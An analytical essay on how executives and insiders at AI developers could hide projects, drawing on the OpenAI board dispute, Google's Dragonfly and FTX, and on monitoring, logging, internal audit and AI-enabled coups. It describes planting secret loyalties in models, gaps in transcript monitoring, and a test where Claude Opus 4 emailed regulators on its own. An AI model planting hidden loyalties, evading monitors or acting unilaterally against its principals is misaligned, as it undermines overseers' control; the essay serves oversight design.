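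OpenAI answered part of that request in November, when it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its safety work from inside the company. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors from one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules are clearer than those the researchers describe, but an employee outside the list could tell Apollo about a manager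 only with the company's knowledge.

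## Concealment by executives

An employee can report a manager to someone more senior, but a report about the chief executive has to go to the board, which gets most of its information about the company from the chief executive. Auditors call it "management override" when a senior person uses their authority to set aside a safeguard that binds everyone else. This rarely requires breaking a rule, because an executive's job already includes appointing reviewers, granting exceptions, deciding what goes into the board's papers and declaring projects confidential, all of which have legitimate everyday uses.

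Override is also hard to detect from records. When an engineer copies model weights without permission, the log lacks an approval, but if the chief executive tells the head of security to approve the copy, the log contains a request and an approval in the proper order.

### How rank weakens each safeguard

| Safeguard | What an executive can do | What keeps some force |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Ask a subordinate to consent | An approver whom the executive cannot dismiss |
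| Peer review | Choose the reviewer, or leave no time to read | The change itself, which someone can read later |
| Audit log | Restrict who may search it, or shorten how long the company keeps it | Root hashes that an outsider holds |
| Staff monitoring | Exempt senior accounts, or have a case closed | Evidence outside the company |
| Model audit | Pick the auditors, the copy they test or the summary | The weights and the raw results |
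| Reporting channel | Learn who complained, and end their career | A direct route to a director or regulator |

Safeguards that depend on a colleague refusing a request weaken the most when the request comes from an executive. Suppose that staff refuse 90 per cent of improper requests from a peer but only 30 per cent of those from the chief executive. Two independent approvers would then let through 1 per cent of the peer's requests (0.1²) and 49 per cent of the chief executive's (0.7²). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why adding approvers helps less when all of them work for the person asking.

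Logs and stored copies of a model are more dependable safeguards, because somebody can examine them after the executive has left, but they help little if the harm is already done.

### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

In November 2023 six people sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. On 17 November Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said in an announcement that day that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples (OpenAI,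 2023).

Altman returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Toner gave examples in an interview the following May. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright, and that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also alleged that he:

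- had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company;
- had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes;
- had lied to other directors to get her removed after she published a paper he disliked.

The allegation about safety processes is the most serious for oversight, because directors who are misinformed about them can't tell whether the processes work.

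Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the new board, rejected her account in the Economist. They wrote that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. The point about ChatGPT is fair, since few people at OpenAI expected it to be a hit. Altman's candour towards new directors after a crisis is weak evidence of how he treated the previous directors. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name as a quick, temporary arrangement, and it transferred control to someone else in 2024.

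The new board had also hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that:

- the directors' announcement had accurately described their decision and their reasons;
- the cause was a breakdown of trust, and not concern about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development;
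- the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer;
- they had been within their discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

A finding that the directors described their reasons accurately does not establish that those reasons were correct. The summary contains no conclusion on whether Altman misled anyone, and OpenAI has not published a full report. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the review. A person with direct knowledge called that a lie, according to an extract in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

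### What witnesses said under oath

More evidence emerged from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose. In testimony on 1 October 2025, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that an independent director, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots, and that he responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other.

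Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors in a form that would disappear. He thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions, so he didn't send it to him. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about several other people named in the memo, including the executive Jason Kwon, whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. Sutskever had not spoken to any of them about it and said he had not thought to. He didn't know whether the model in that episode had gone through OpenAI's safety board. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and he blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience.

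Murati's testimony became public at the trial in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She answered no when asked whether he was telling the truth. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) also reports her complaint that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite.

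Toner testified that no single incident had caused Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he attributed the dispute to misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

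The trial didn't establish whether Altman had deceived his directors. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May because he had sued too late, without deciding their merits. Even a verdict on the merits would not have answered that question, because the claims concerned OpenAI's change of structure.

Altman's defenders have explained why the directors did not know about ChatGPT's launch, but have not denied that they were unaware of it. Two of his closest colleagues have said under oath that he was untruthful. One of them, Sutskever, had a large financial reason to protect the company, since Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. Sutskever came to regret his part in the dismissal and voted to bring Altman back, but he testified that he did so to save the company, so he may still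 have believed the memo. Whether Altman meant to deceive anyone is still disputed. Nothing published points to a single hidden aim, so calling this a concealed project would go too far, but directors who cannot rely on what executives tell them would have trouble detecting one.

A pattern of incidents is stronger evidence of deception when the incidents come from independent sources. Suppose a director starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that an executive is deceiving the board, and that each omission is three times as likely from a deceiver as from someone honest but busy. One omission raises the suspicion to about 14 per cent, and five independent ones raise it to about 93 per cent. If all five reached the director through one colleague, who chose which ones to pass on, they might count as only two independent omissions, which would raise the suspicion to about 32 per cent. The OpenAI directors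 had some experience of their own to draw on, but the 52-page memo added less independent evidence than a reader might assume from its length.

### Dragonfly and Google's privacy reviewers

In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google had been developing a censored search service for China, named Dragonfly, since the spring of 2017. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder and a director of its parent company, reportedly told staff that he had not known about it until the press coverage.

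Companies normally keep unreleased products quiet. In November, Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on Dragonfly's privacy review before he left Google, made a more troubling allegation. He told The Intercept that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of business in China, did not think the security, privacy and legal teams should be able to question his product decisions. The Intercept also reported that managers had kept privacy and security staff out of important meetings.

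Google replied that the project was exploratory and that its team had consulted many privacy and security engineers. It said that no product could launch without a full privacy review, and that Dragonfly had never reached that stage. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a review at launch can protect users but still come too late to influence the design. Reviewers who miss two years of meetings also have to rely on the project team's description of what it built.

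In December, The Intercept reported that the privacy team had not known that Dragonfly's engineers were studying searches people in China made on 265.com, a website Google owned. After the team confronted the managers responsible, the engineers lost access to the data and most of the work stopped. A Google vice-president told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

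Google's chief executive knew about Dragonfly, but if Zunger is right, the project was concealed from the people whose job was to examine it. Google had no rule against keeping a project confidential from its assigned reviewers.

### FTX's exemption for its owner's firm

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was also one of FTX's customers. When an ordinary customer's losses approached the value of their deposits, the exchange's software closed their positions. At Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, FTX's co-founder Gary Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had told him and another engineer, Nishad Singh, to let Alameda's balance fall below zero. They changed the code at the end of July 2019. On the same day, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's.

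Alameda's credit limit eventually reached $65 billion, and the firm took about $8 billion of customers' money that it could not return, according to Gary Wang. The Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint alleges that Bankman-Fried hid Alameda's special treatment from investors while promoting FTX as a safe exchange with sophisticated risk controls. FTX collapsed in November 2022 when customers tried to withdraw their money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

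Three people knew about the exemption from the start, so a rule requiring only a second engineer's approval would not have stopped it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that staff at LedgerX, an FTX subsidiary in the United States, had found the exemption in the code months before the collapse. Their concern reached Singh, who had helped to create the exemption.

FTX needed someone outside Bankman-Fried's control to receive a regular list of every account exempt from the usual rules. The list would have been short, and his own firm would have been on it. But FTX had hardly anyone who could fill that role. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that many of its companies had never held a board meeting.

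### Directors who can check for themselves

A board could employ a few people of its own, pay them from a budget that the chief executive doesn't control, and give them the right to read any record and interview anyone. At OpenAI, such staff could easily have checked the claim about the safety board by asking Kwon what he had told Altman and looking up whether the model had gone through a review. They might have found evidence that employees would accept, or they might have cleared Altman of that charge, and either result would have been more useful to the directors than a memo they could not show anyone.

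At Google, such staff could have asked for a list of projects closed to the usual reviewers. If they hadn't asked, they might have missed Dragonfly for as long as Brin says he did, because even with the right to read every record, they might not have known what to look for.

This remedy would have failed at FTX, because a controlling owner can choose directors who won't use their powers. It could fail for the same reason at any AI developer whose founder holds most of the votes.

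### Safety reports that bypass the chief executive

Directors could also receive a regular report directly from the people who run safety reviews. It would list each model released, whether it passed a review, and who granted any exception. The chief executive could add comments to the report but not edit it.

This remedy closely fits an episode at OpenAI, in which Microsoft released an early version of a new OpenAI model in India without completing a required safety review. According to the New Yorker extract in thezvi's commentary, Altman did not mention this during many hours of briefing the board, and McCauley learned of it only because an employee took her aside as she left a meeting. With a report that had one line for each release, directors would not have depended on that conversation. They could also have compared Altman's descriptions of the safety processes with those of the people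 running them.

Reviewers can report that managers shut them out of a meeting but, as Dragonfly shows, they can't report a project they have never heard of. The report therefore needs a second source, such as the finance team's list of everything that uses staff or computing power. At an AI developer, a training run large enough to matter would be on that list even if its purpose were secret.

FTX had no independent reviewers to write such a report. Gary Wang and Singh could have written one, but they were taking part in the fraud.

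### Independent trustees

Trustees are more independent of management than directors are. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, according to an October 2026 Fortune report on the company's stock-market filing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewer. It also committed to briefing them regularly.

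The trustees have a veto in some cases. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes a rule that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report when a decision rests heavily on marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve the report themselves. thezvi would prefer to require the trust's approval for any substantial increase in capabilities, and objects that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes. If executives judge how heavily a decision rests on marginal risk, they also influence whether the trustees get a vote.

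The trustees' information is similarly limited, because executives can leave something out of a briefing, as Altman allegedly did, and the trustees can request a review only of what they know to ask about. The power to approve the reviewer is therefore probably more valuable than the briefings. The trust's authority has no end date, but it can be amended, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost all matters other than the election of directors.

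OpenAI's experience shows the risk of relying on legal powers alone. Its independent directors held no equity and could dismiss the chief executive, which is as much formal power as most trustees could hope for. They lost that power within a week because staff and investors sided with Altman, and the directors had not prepared an explanation that might have changed anyone's mind. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they acted against a popular chief executive, so they need evidence they can show employees without exposing its sources.

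### Security rules that bind the chief executive

Some safeguards can work without anyone having to confront an executive. For example, a developer's release system could block publication of a model until the safety board signs its hash. The model would then stay blocked even if the chief executive said that the lawyers had waived the review. On Murati's account, this would have replaced a dispute over what Altman told her with a check for whether a signature existed. Google could have used a similar control to keep Dragonfly's engineers out of the 265.com data until the privacy team agreed.

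The chief executive could defeat the lock by replacing a key-holder, such as the head of the safety board, with someone willing to sign. To prevent this, the developer would need to require the board of directors' consent before anyone dismisses or reassigns a key-holder, as companies often do for the head of internal audit. Any change to the lock should also send an automatic notice to a director. At FTX, such a notice could have revealed the exemption in 2019, but only if there had been an independent director to read it and Bankman-Fried had been unable to order the notice's removal.

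Anthropic recommends roughly this for the whole industry, including safeguards against insiders up to the chief executive, but does not promise to follow the recommendation alone. thezvi supports the recommendation but argues that Anthropic should be trying very hard to meet at least the standard it wants for everyone else. A company might hold back because controls on insiders slow research, and adopting them alone may cause it to lose ground to rivals. That reason applies less to controls on the chief executive, who has little need to handle weights personally. A developer could remove its executives' technical access immediately with almost no effect on research, but it would still need to address the orders they give, which is a harder problem.

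### Confidentiality and speed are part of the job

Executives can object that a chief executive has to keep secrets from most of the company when negotiating a merger, investigating a colleague or planning a product. They can add that some decisions can't wait for a committee, and that a leader who has to justify each one to a board's staff may stop taking useful risks.

The objection justifies secrecy towards staff and competitors, but not towards the people appointed to oversee the work. A developer could keep a register of confidential projects that only two or three independent directors and their staff can read. Each entry would give the project's purpose, its budget, the reviewers with access and the date the secrecy expires. Under such a rule, Dragonfly could have stayed secret from 87,000 employees as long as Beaumont gave the privacy team access. For urgent decisions, an executive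 could act first and report the exception within two days. A false entry would also be much better evidence of deception than a subject that never came up at a meeting.

A more awkward objection is that overseers have interests too. One or two days after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a merger influenced the dismissal. Still, a chief executive could reasonably hesitate to give every technical secret to directors who might soon be negotiating with a rival.

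Directors with access to the register should therefore declare their ties to competitors and stay out of matters those ties affect, and the company should log which entries they read. The executive also deserves a hearing. OpenAI's directors had good reason to secure the evidence before they questioned Altman. Once they had the memo, they could have copied the relevant records to a place he did not control, put the specific allegations to him and checked his answers with the witnesses. That might have taken a week or two, a short delay given that Sutskever had already been thinking about the decision for a year.

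## How AI workers change what one person can hide

Executives who get around every formal safeguard still need people to do the work. At FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried relied on two engineers to exempt his trading firm from the usual rules. Anyone asked to help with a concealed project might refuse or tell somebody about it. AI workers weaken this check, because one person can direct a lot of skilled work without confiding in a colleague.

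### Why large secrets have needed accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to seize power over a country. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom will refuse illegal or unethical orders. This check would disappear if a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only the leader.

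Most of the report's scenarios involve governments and armies, but one is set at an AI developer. The company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. If an executive ordered a human engineer to plant a secret loyalty in the next model, the engineer could refuse simply because it was wrong, but the system would comply, since doing so may not be illegal.

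In an interview on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson adds that leaders who need many supporters must give them a justification they can accept, which limits how brazen those leaders can be. Similarly, an insider with 20 helpers needs a cover story that satisfies all 20, including the ones who know the work best.

Suppose each accomplice independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a project. With 20 accomplices, the project has about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret (0.95²⁰). With two, it has about a 90 per cent chance (0.95²).

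These figures leave out the people who refuse to join. If half of the people an insider approaches refuse, recruiting 20 accomplices means about 20 refusals. If each person who refuses has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reports it is about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰). With two refusals, it is 64 per cent. Recruiting accomplices may therefore be riskier than keeping them quiet, and an insider who uses AI can avoid most of that recruiting.

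The 5 per cent is a guess, and Google's Dragonfly project suggests that it could be much too high. If 300 people knew about Dragonfly for the 16 months or so before the press did, one exposure in 4,800 person-months implies a chance of roughly 0.25 per cent per person per year. At that rate, 20 people would keep a secret for a year about 95 per cent of the time. One case is weak evidence for a rate, and Google's management had approved Dragonfly. People probably talk more readily about work that they think nobody has approved. But at FTX three people knew about the exemption for more than three years and did not expose it, although it was part of a fraud. Accomplices seem unlikely to expose a project when they are few and have a lot to lose.

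The argument also matters only for projects too large for one person to do alone. Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand of Google's files without any known help from colleagues there, so AI would have made little difference to the number of people who knew. Planting a sophisticated behaviour in a model is a larger project, because somebody has to write the training data, train the model and test the result.

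### How much of the work AI does now

Forethought's argument assumed AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. Developers have since handed a lot of work to AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic, using ratings from its own models, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised, corrected it and approved the results. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time.

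In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. If a day of AI effort were as productive as a day of human labour, one researcher with an average share of the AI effort could do the work of 6.7 people. A project that used to need 20 people would need three, and on the 5 per cent assumption it would stay secret about 86 per cent of the time. That equivalence is doubtful, since AI agents waste some effort and are much better at some tasks than others, but an insider might get an above-average share.

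The number of bystanders may fall too. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. An insider at such a company would have 99 colleagues who might notice something odd, rather than thousands.

People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, according to Pistillo and colleagues. An insider who wants to plant something in a released model therefore still has to get past a person who can say no. That check is weaker if the person relies on an AI's summary. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was covertly promoting. Approvers should therefore get the raw test results and settings from a system that the requester cannot instruct.

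### Who can use the strongest models

Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. They also keep helpful-only models, which lack the usual refusals, partly because a model that refuses dangerous questions is hard to test for dangerous knowledge. An insider with access to a helpful-only model can use it for skilled work without it refusing.

Forethought expects developers to restrict access as models become more dangerous. That is a sensible protection against theft and misuse by ordinary staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption from both the restrictions and the monitoring, arguing that this would save time or reduce legal liability. Executives also influence who gets computing power, so they could run far more copies of a model than anyone else. In the extreme case, only the executives, whom everyone else is supposed to oversee, would have the best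 model. Auditors with weaker models might then be unable to find what the executives' model had planted.

Outsiders know little about who has this access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to describe how they use a model internally. Neither specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose, and there is no standard way to report them.

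Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use each internal model, how senior those employees are, what tiers of access exist, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, because rivals or attackers could exploit some of this information.

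A count of users would help, though it might be more useful to know how many of them are exempt from logging. If 40 people can use a helpful-only model and the company logs all of them, investigators can reconstruct what each one did. If three of the 40 are exempt, those three matter more than the other 37. Someone independent also has to check these counts. Pistillo and colleagues note that in the most extensive outside assessment of an AI developer's automation so far, the published version omitted most of the decisive evidence.

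### Instructions leave a record

Two people who plan a fraud in person may leave nothing for an investigator to find. An insider who uses AI has to give it instructions, which the company can log. Even if the insider hides the aim from the AI by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks, the log still shows who asked for each one.

The record is useful only if somebody reads the relevant part. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million. Suppose a concealed project takes 2,000 sessions. If staff chose what to read at random from all transcripts, they would have a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these sessions.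 If the monitors flagged all 2,000 and staff chose at random from the flags, the chance would be about 63 per cent. In practice, AI filters and summarises the flags before staff see them, which could raise or lower that chance. In either case, detection depends mostly on whether the automated monitor recognises the project.

AI already reads all code changes and could do the same with staff records. It can also catch misconduct quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an AI agent's misconduct within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. By contrast, the frauds that colleagues reported in the ACFE's survey had typically lasted a year. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an AI agent's misconduct may be much easier to recognise than an employee's hidden purpose.

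### A refusal is not a report

A model may also decline to help. In some ways it can do so more easily than an employee, since it has no salary, visa or shares to lose. But copies of a model do not act independently the way 20 people do. If one copy accepts a cover story, the others probably will too, so 20 copies may provide little more protection than one. Likewise, if a model reliably refuses a certain request, it will do so across thousands of attempts.

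A person who refuses to help with a concealed project still knows about it and can tell somebody, whereas a model's refusal may have no effect outside the conversation. If a model refuses 90 per cent of improper requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting help at least once, but will also leave about 18 refusals in the log. A developer that reviews repeated refusals can therefore notice the attempts even when the model eventually complies. Many repeated refusals will have innocent explanations, because staff who test models for safety routinely provoke them.

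### What developers tell their models about insiders

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Suppose Frank, an engineer, asks an internal model to add examples that favour his brother's company to the post-training data, and to describe the change as a bug fix. The leading documents differ on how the model should handle his request.

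The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution addresses insiders most directly. It places authority in the company's official decision-making processes, not in any individual employee. If someone inside Anthropic tries to bypass those processes, Claude should treat their instructions as illegitimate. If it has strong evidence of this, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but should not deceive anyone, sabotage work or resist being shut down. The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to be one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power would need.

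Under these rules, Claude should refuse Frank's request if it knows what he is doing, but it may not know. It sees the request and whatever records he or the company supplies, so a false work ticket could make the change look approved.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions mainly by source: OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then system-level instructions, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Someone who claims in a user message to be a developer gains no extra authority, which helps against impostors. The ranking helps less against an employee who is able to write system-level instructions but has no permission to write these particular ones, because the model can't tell from the ranking whether a colleague approved them. The model might still refuse if the employee asks it to deceive people.

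Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 concentrates on how AI models behave. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must give priority to the code, then to the policies of the organisation operating them, then to the user's instructions. They must stay within their authorised scope, use only the access a task requires, and stop when their authorisation expires. They must not hide traces of their actions from human auditors. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model should fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it.

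Frank's false description would probably break the rule on auditors, and a model could apply that rule without knowing who had authorised what. This is an advantage over Anthropic's approach, which requires a judgement about legitimacy. But an insider who keeps honest-looking records and stays within their permissions may not break any of Microsoft's rules. The two approaches would work well together.

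None of this is evidence of how models behave when a real insider asks for help. Microsoft has not yet trained a model on its code, which it expects to guide development from 2027. Rules like these offer little protection when the insider uses a helpful-only model. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use such models, or not making them at all. It also warns that technical staff often retrain models as part of ordinary research, and that any retraining could weaken a model's adherence to the rules. It has no full solution and calls for more research.

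### Logging every use of the strongest models

Forethought recommends that developers log how staff use AI and review the logs alongside each person's role. Some misuse is visible only across many sessions, and a request that is routine for one team may be strange coming from another.

The obvious objection to logging these conversations is privacy, since people ask AI systems about illnesses, quarrels with their managers and whether to resign. Erin, who saw her team leader replace a file of test results, might well ask the company's AI how to word her complaint. If her team leader could read the log, a safeguard against concealment would expose her for trying to report it.

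This objection is strong against reading everyone's conversations with an ordinary assistant, but much weaker for helpful-only models and for agents that can change training data. Few people need helpful-only models, and nobody needs one to write a complaint. A developer could log all use of these systems, including the chief executive's, and offer staff a separate assistant for everything else, with tighter limits on who may read its records.

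### Giving several teams the same model

Forethought would counter exclusive access by giving employees and auditors the same AI research capabilities as executives, so that nobody can plant something the others lack the tools to find. It would also give board members and outside bodies access to models that are good at strategy, but would share military capabilities much less widely.

Wider access creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. If each user has a 0.1 per cent chance of having a concealed project, the chance that at least one user has one is about 1 per cent with ten users and 39 per cent with 500. But a developer can prevent a monopoly with far fewer than 500 users. With ten people in each of three separate teams, such as research, security and internal audit, the chance would be only about 3 per cent. They could use the model through a logged service that doesn't let them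 copy its weights.

Even when executives and auditors can use the same model, an executive who can run 10,000 copies has a large advantage over an auditor who can run ten. The audit team therefore needs its own allocation of computing power that the executives it examines cannot reduce.

### Letting models report what they see

Forethought also proposes configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A developer could extend this to concealed projects, which would restore some of the risk that a helper will talk, a risk that AI workers remove. Models need to report such requests as well as refuse them, because Davidson said in the AXRP interview that a coup could succeed with 10 per cent of AI systems secretly loyal to its leader, provided that the other 90 per cent did nothing to stop it.

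Models can already report suspected wrongdoing without anyone planning it. In tests Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented drug company, found evidence of falsified trial data and emailed regulators. The fraud was real in that scenario, but a model that mistook an authorised security test for wrongdoing and reported it could ruin an innocent person's career before anyone checked the facts.

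Even a very accurate model would make many false reports. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, one false report per million transcripts would produce 50 to 100 every week, at least as many as the cases that Anthropic's staff now read. As with staff monitoring, nearly all of them would concern innocent people. Someone could also plant misleading documents to get a colleague into trouble.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both decided that their models should not report misconduct to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts that such reporting could be justified in principle, but rules it out for now because Claude's judgement is not good enough and society has no arrangements for handling reports from AIs. OpenAI's Model Spec lists whistleblowing among the aims that a model should not pursue for its own sake.

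Both positions are compatible with an authorised internal channel. A model could send a short note, with the relevant extract, through the channel that staff use. Recipients should treat the note like a monitoring alert, and should not tell the employee's manager until they have other evidence. To keep the number of notes manageable, the developer could start with a few serious acts, such as attempts to copy weights without approval or to falsify a safety result, and measure how many notes are mistaken before adding more.

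### Who controls the rules

All of these rules depend on the people who write them. An executive who can change the training data, the system prompt or the published rules could make a model obey one person and refuse everyone else. In the first Grok incident, a single added instruction changed the model's behaviour, and users found it because they could read the prompt. If someone changed an internal model's rules, there might be no users able to read them and notice the change.

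Making models harder to change would create a different danger, because a developer needs to be able to fix a model whose rules are wrong. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown. But a model that accepts every correction will also accept one from an insider who has taken control of the correction process, so the organisation has to provide the check on that person. A developer could require people from different departments to approve any change to the rules, and send each change automatically to an independent director.

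Publishing the rules also helps, and Forethought would at least give outside overseers the full version for models that do sensitive work. It concedes that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that they still help, because some people would take power only if it were easy, and because a leader who wants to remove a safeguard that works and imposes little burden has to explain why. That explanation would be useful evidence, provided someone outside the leader's control had to hear it.

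## Internal audit, outside audit and legal duties

An internal audit unit tests whether an organisation's safeguards work and reports the results to the board, independently of the teams it examines. Managers can announce a rule that two people must approve access to model weights, but the software on one system may never enforce it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. A routine test on every platform would probably have revealed this in the first round.

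Banks and listed companies have had internal auditors for decades. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examined how AI developers could do the same. They found little evidence that existing outside checks covered a developer's governance and organisational controls as well as narrow technical questions, such as a model's dangerous abilities.

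### From the mandate to the test

The board first gives the auditors a written mandate to read any record and interview anyone. The head of the audit unit reports to the board instead of the chief executive.

The auditors then decide what to test. In the method that Gomez and colleagues describe, auditors study how the company works, assess its risks, list everything they could audit and propose a plan for the board to approve. They choose what to audit according to risk instead of reviewing each department in turn. The plan can cover the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and logs) or governance (such as who may override a release decision).

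An audit meant to reveal concealed projects would probably do better to start with systems and governance than with models. A model's good behaviour does not stop somebody from copying its weights. Findings about models also go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly model audit would be roughly three releases behind by the time of the next audit. An approval system may hardly change in that time.

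Suppose the board chooses to audit approvals for access to model weights. The auditors follow one real request from start to finish to check that the process could work as designed. Before they look at other cases, they also write down what will count as a failure: a missing work ticket, one person using two accounts to request and approve access, a permission that did not expire, or a copy of a file that the request did not name. Otherwise, managers could argue each failure away.

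### What 60 faultless approvals prove

Suppose a developer granted 2,000 approvals last year. Auditors pick 60 at random, check each against the logs and find no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, that chance is about 55 per cent, so a clean sample would not be surprising. At 5 per cent, it falls to 4.6 per cent.

To find the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible, the auditors set the chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

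p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 per cent

If auditors check a random sample of 60 approvals and find no failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. In a year with about 2,000 approvals, that still allows for almost 100 faulty ones. When a sample contains no failures, dividing 3 by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit, so the auditors would need about 300 clean cases to bring it down to 1 per cent. A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8 per cent.

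A random sample is good for judging how well staff follow a rule, but it would probably miss a single bad approval. So the auditors should also check every emergency grant, every request from an executive, and pairs of colleagues who always approve each other's requests. They should count these cases separately, because they are a poor basis for estimating the failure rate elsewhere.

Worse, access without any approval cannot appear among the 60 approvals. The auditors also have to sample occasions when the storage system released weights and look for the approval behind each. I expect this second sample to matter more for concealed projects.

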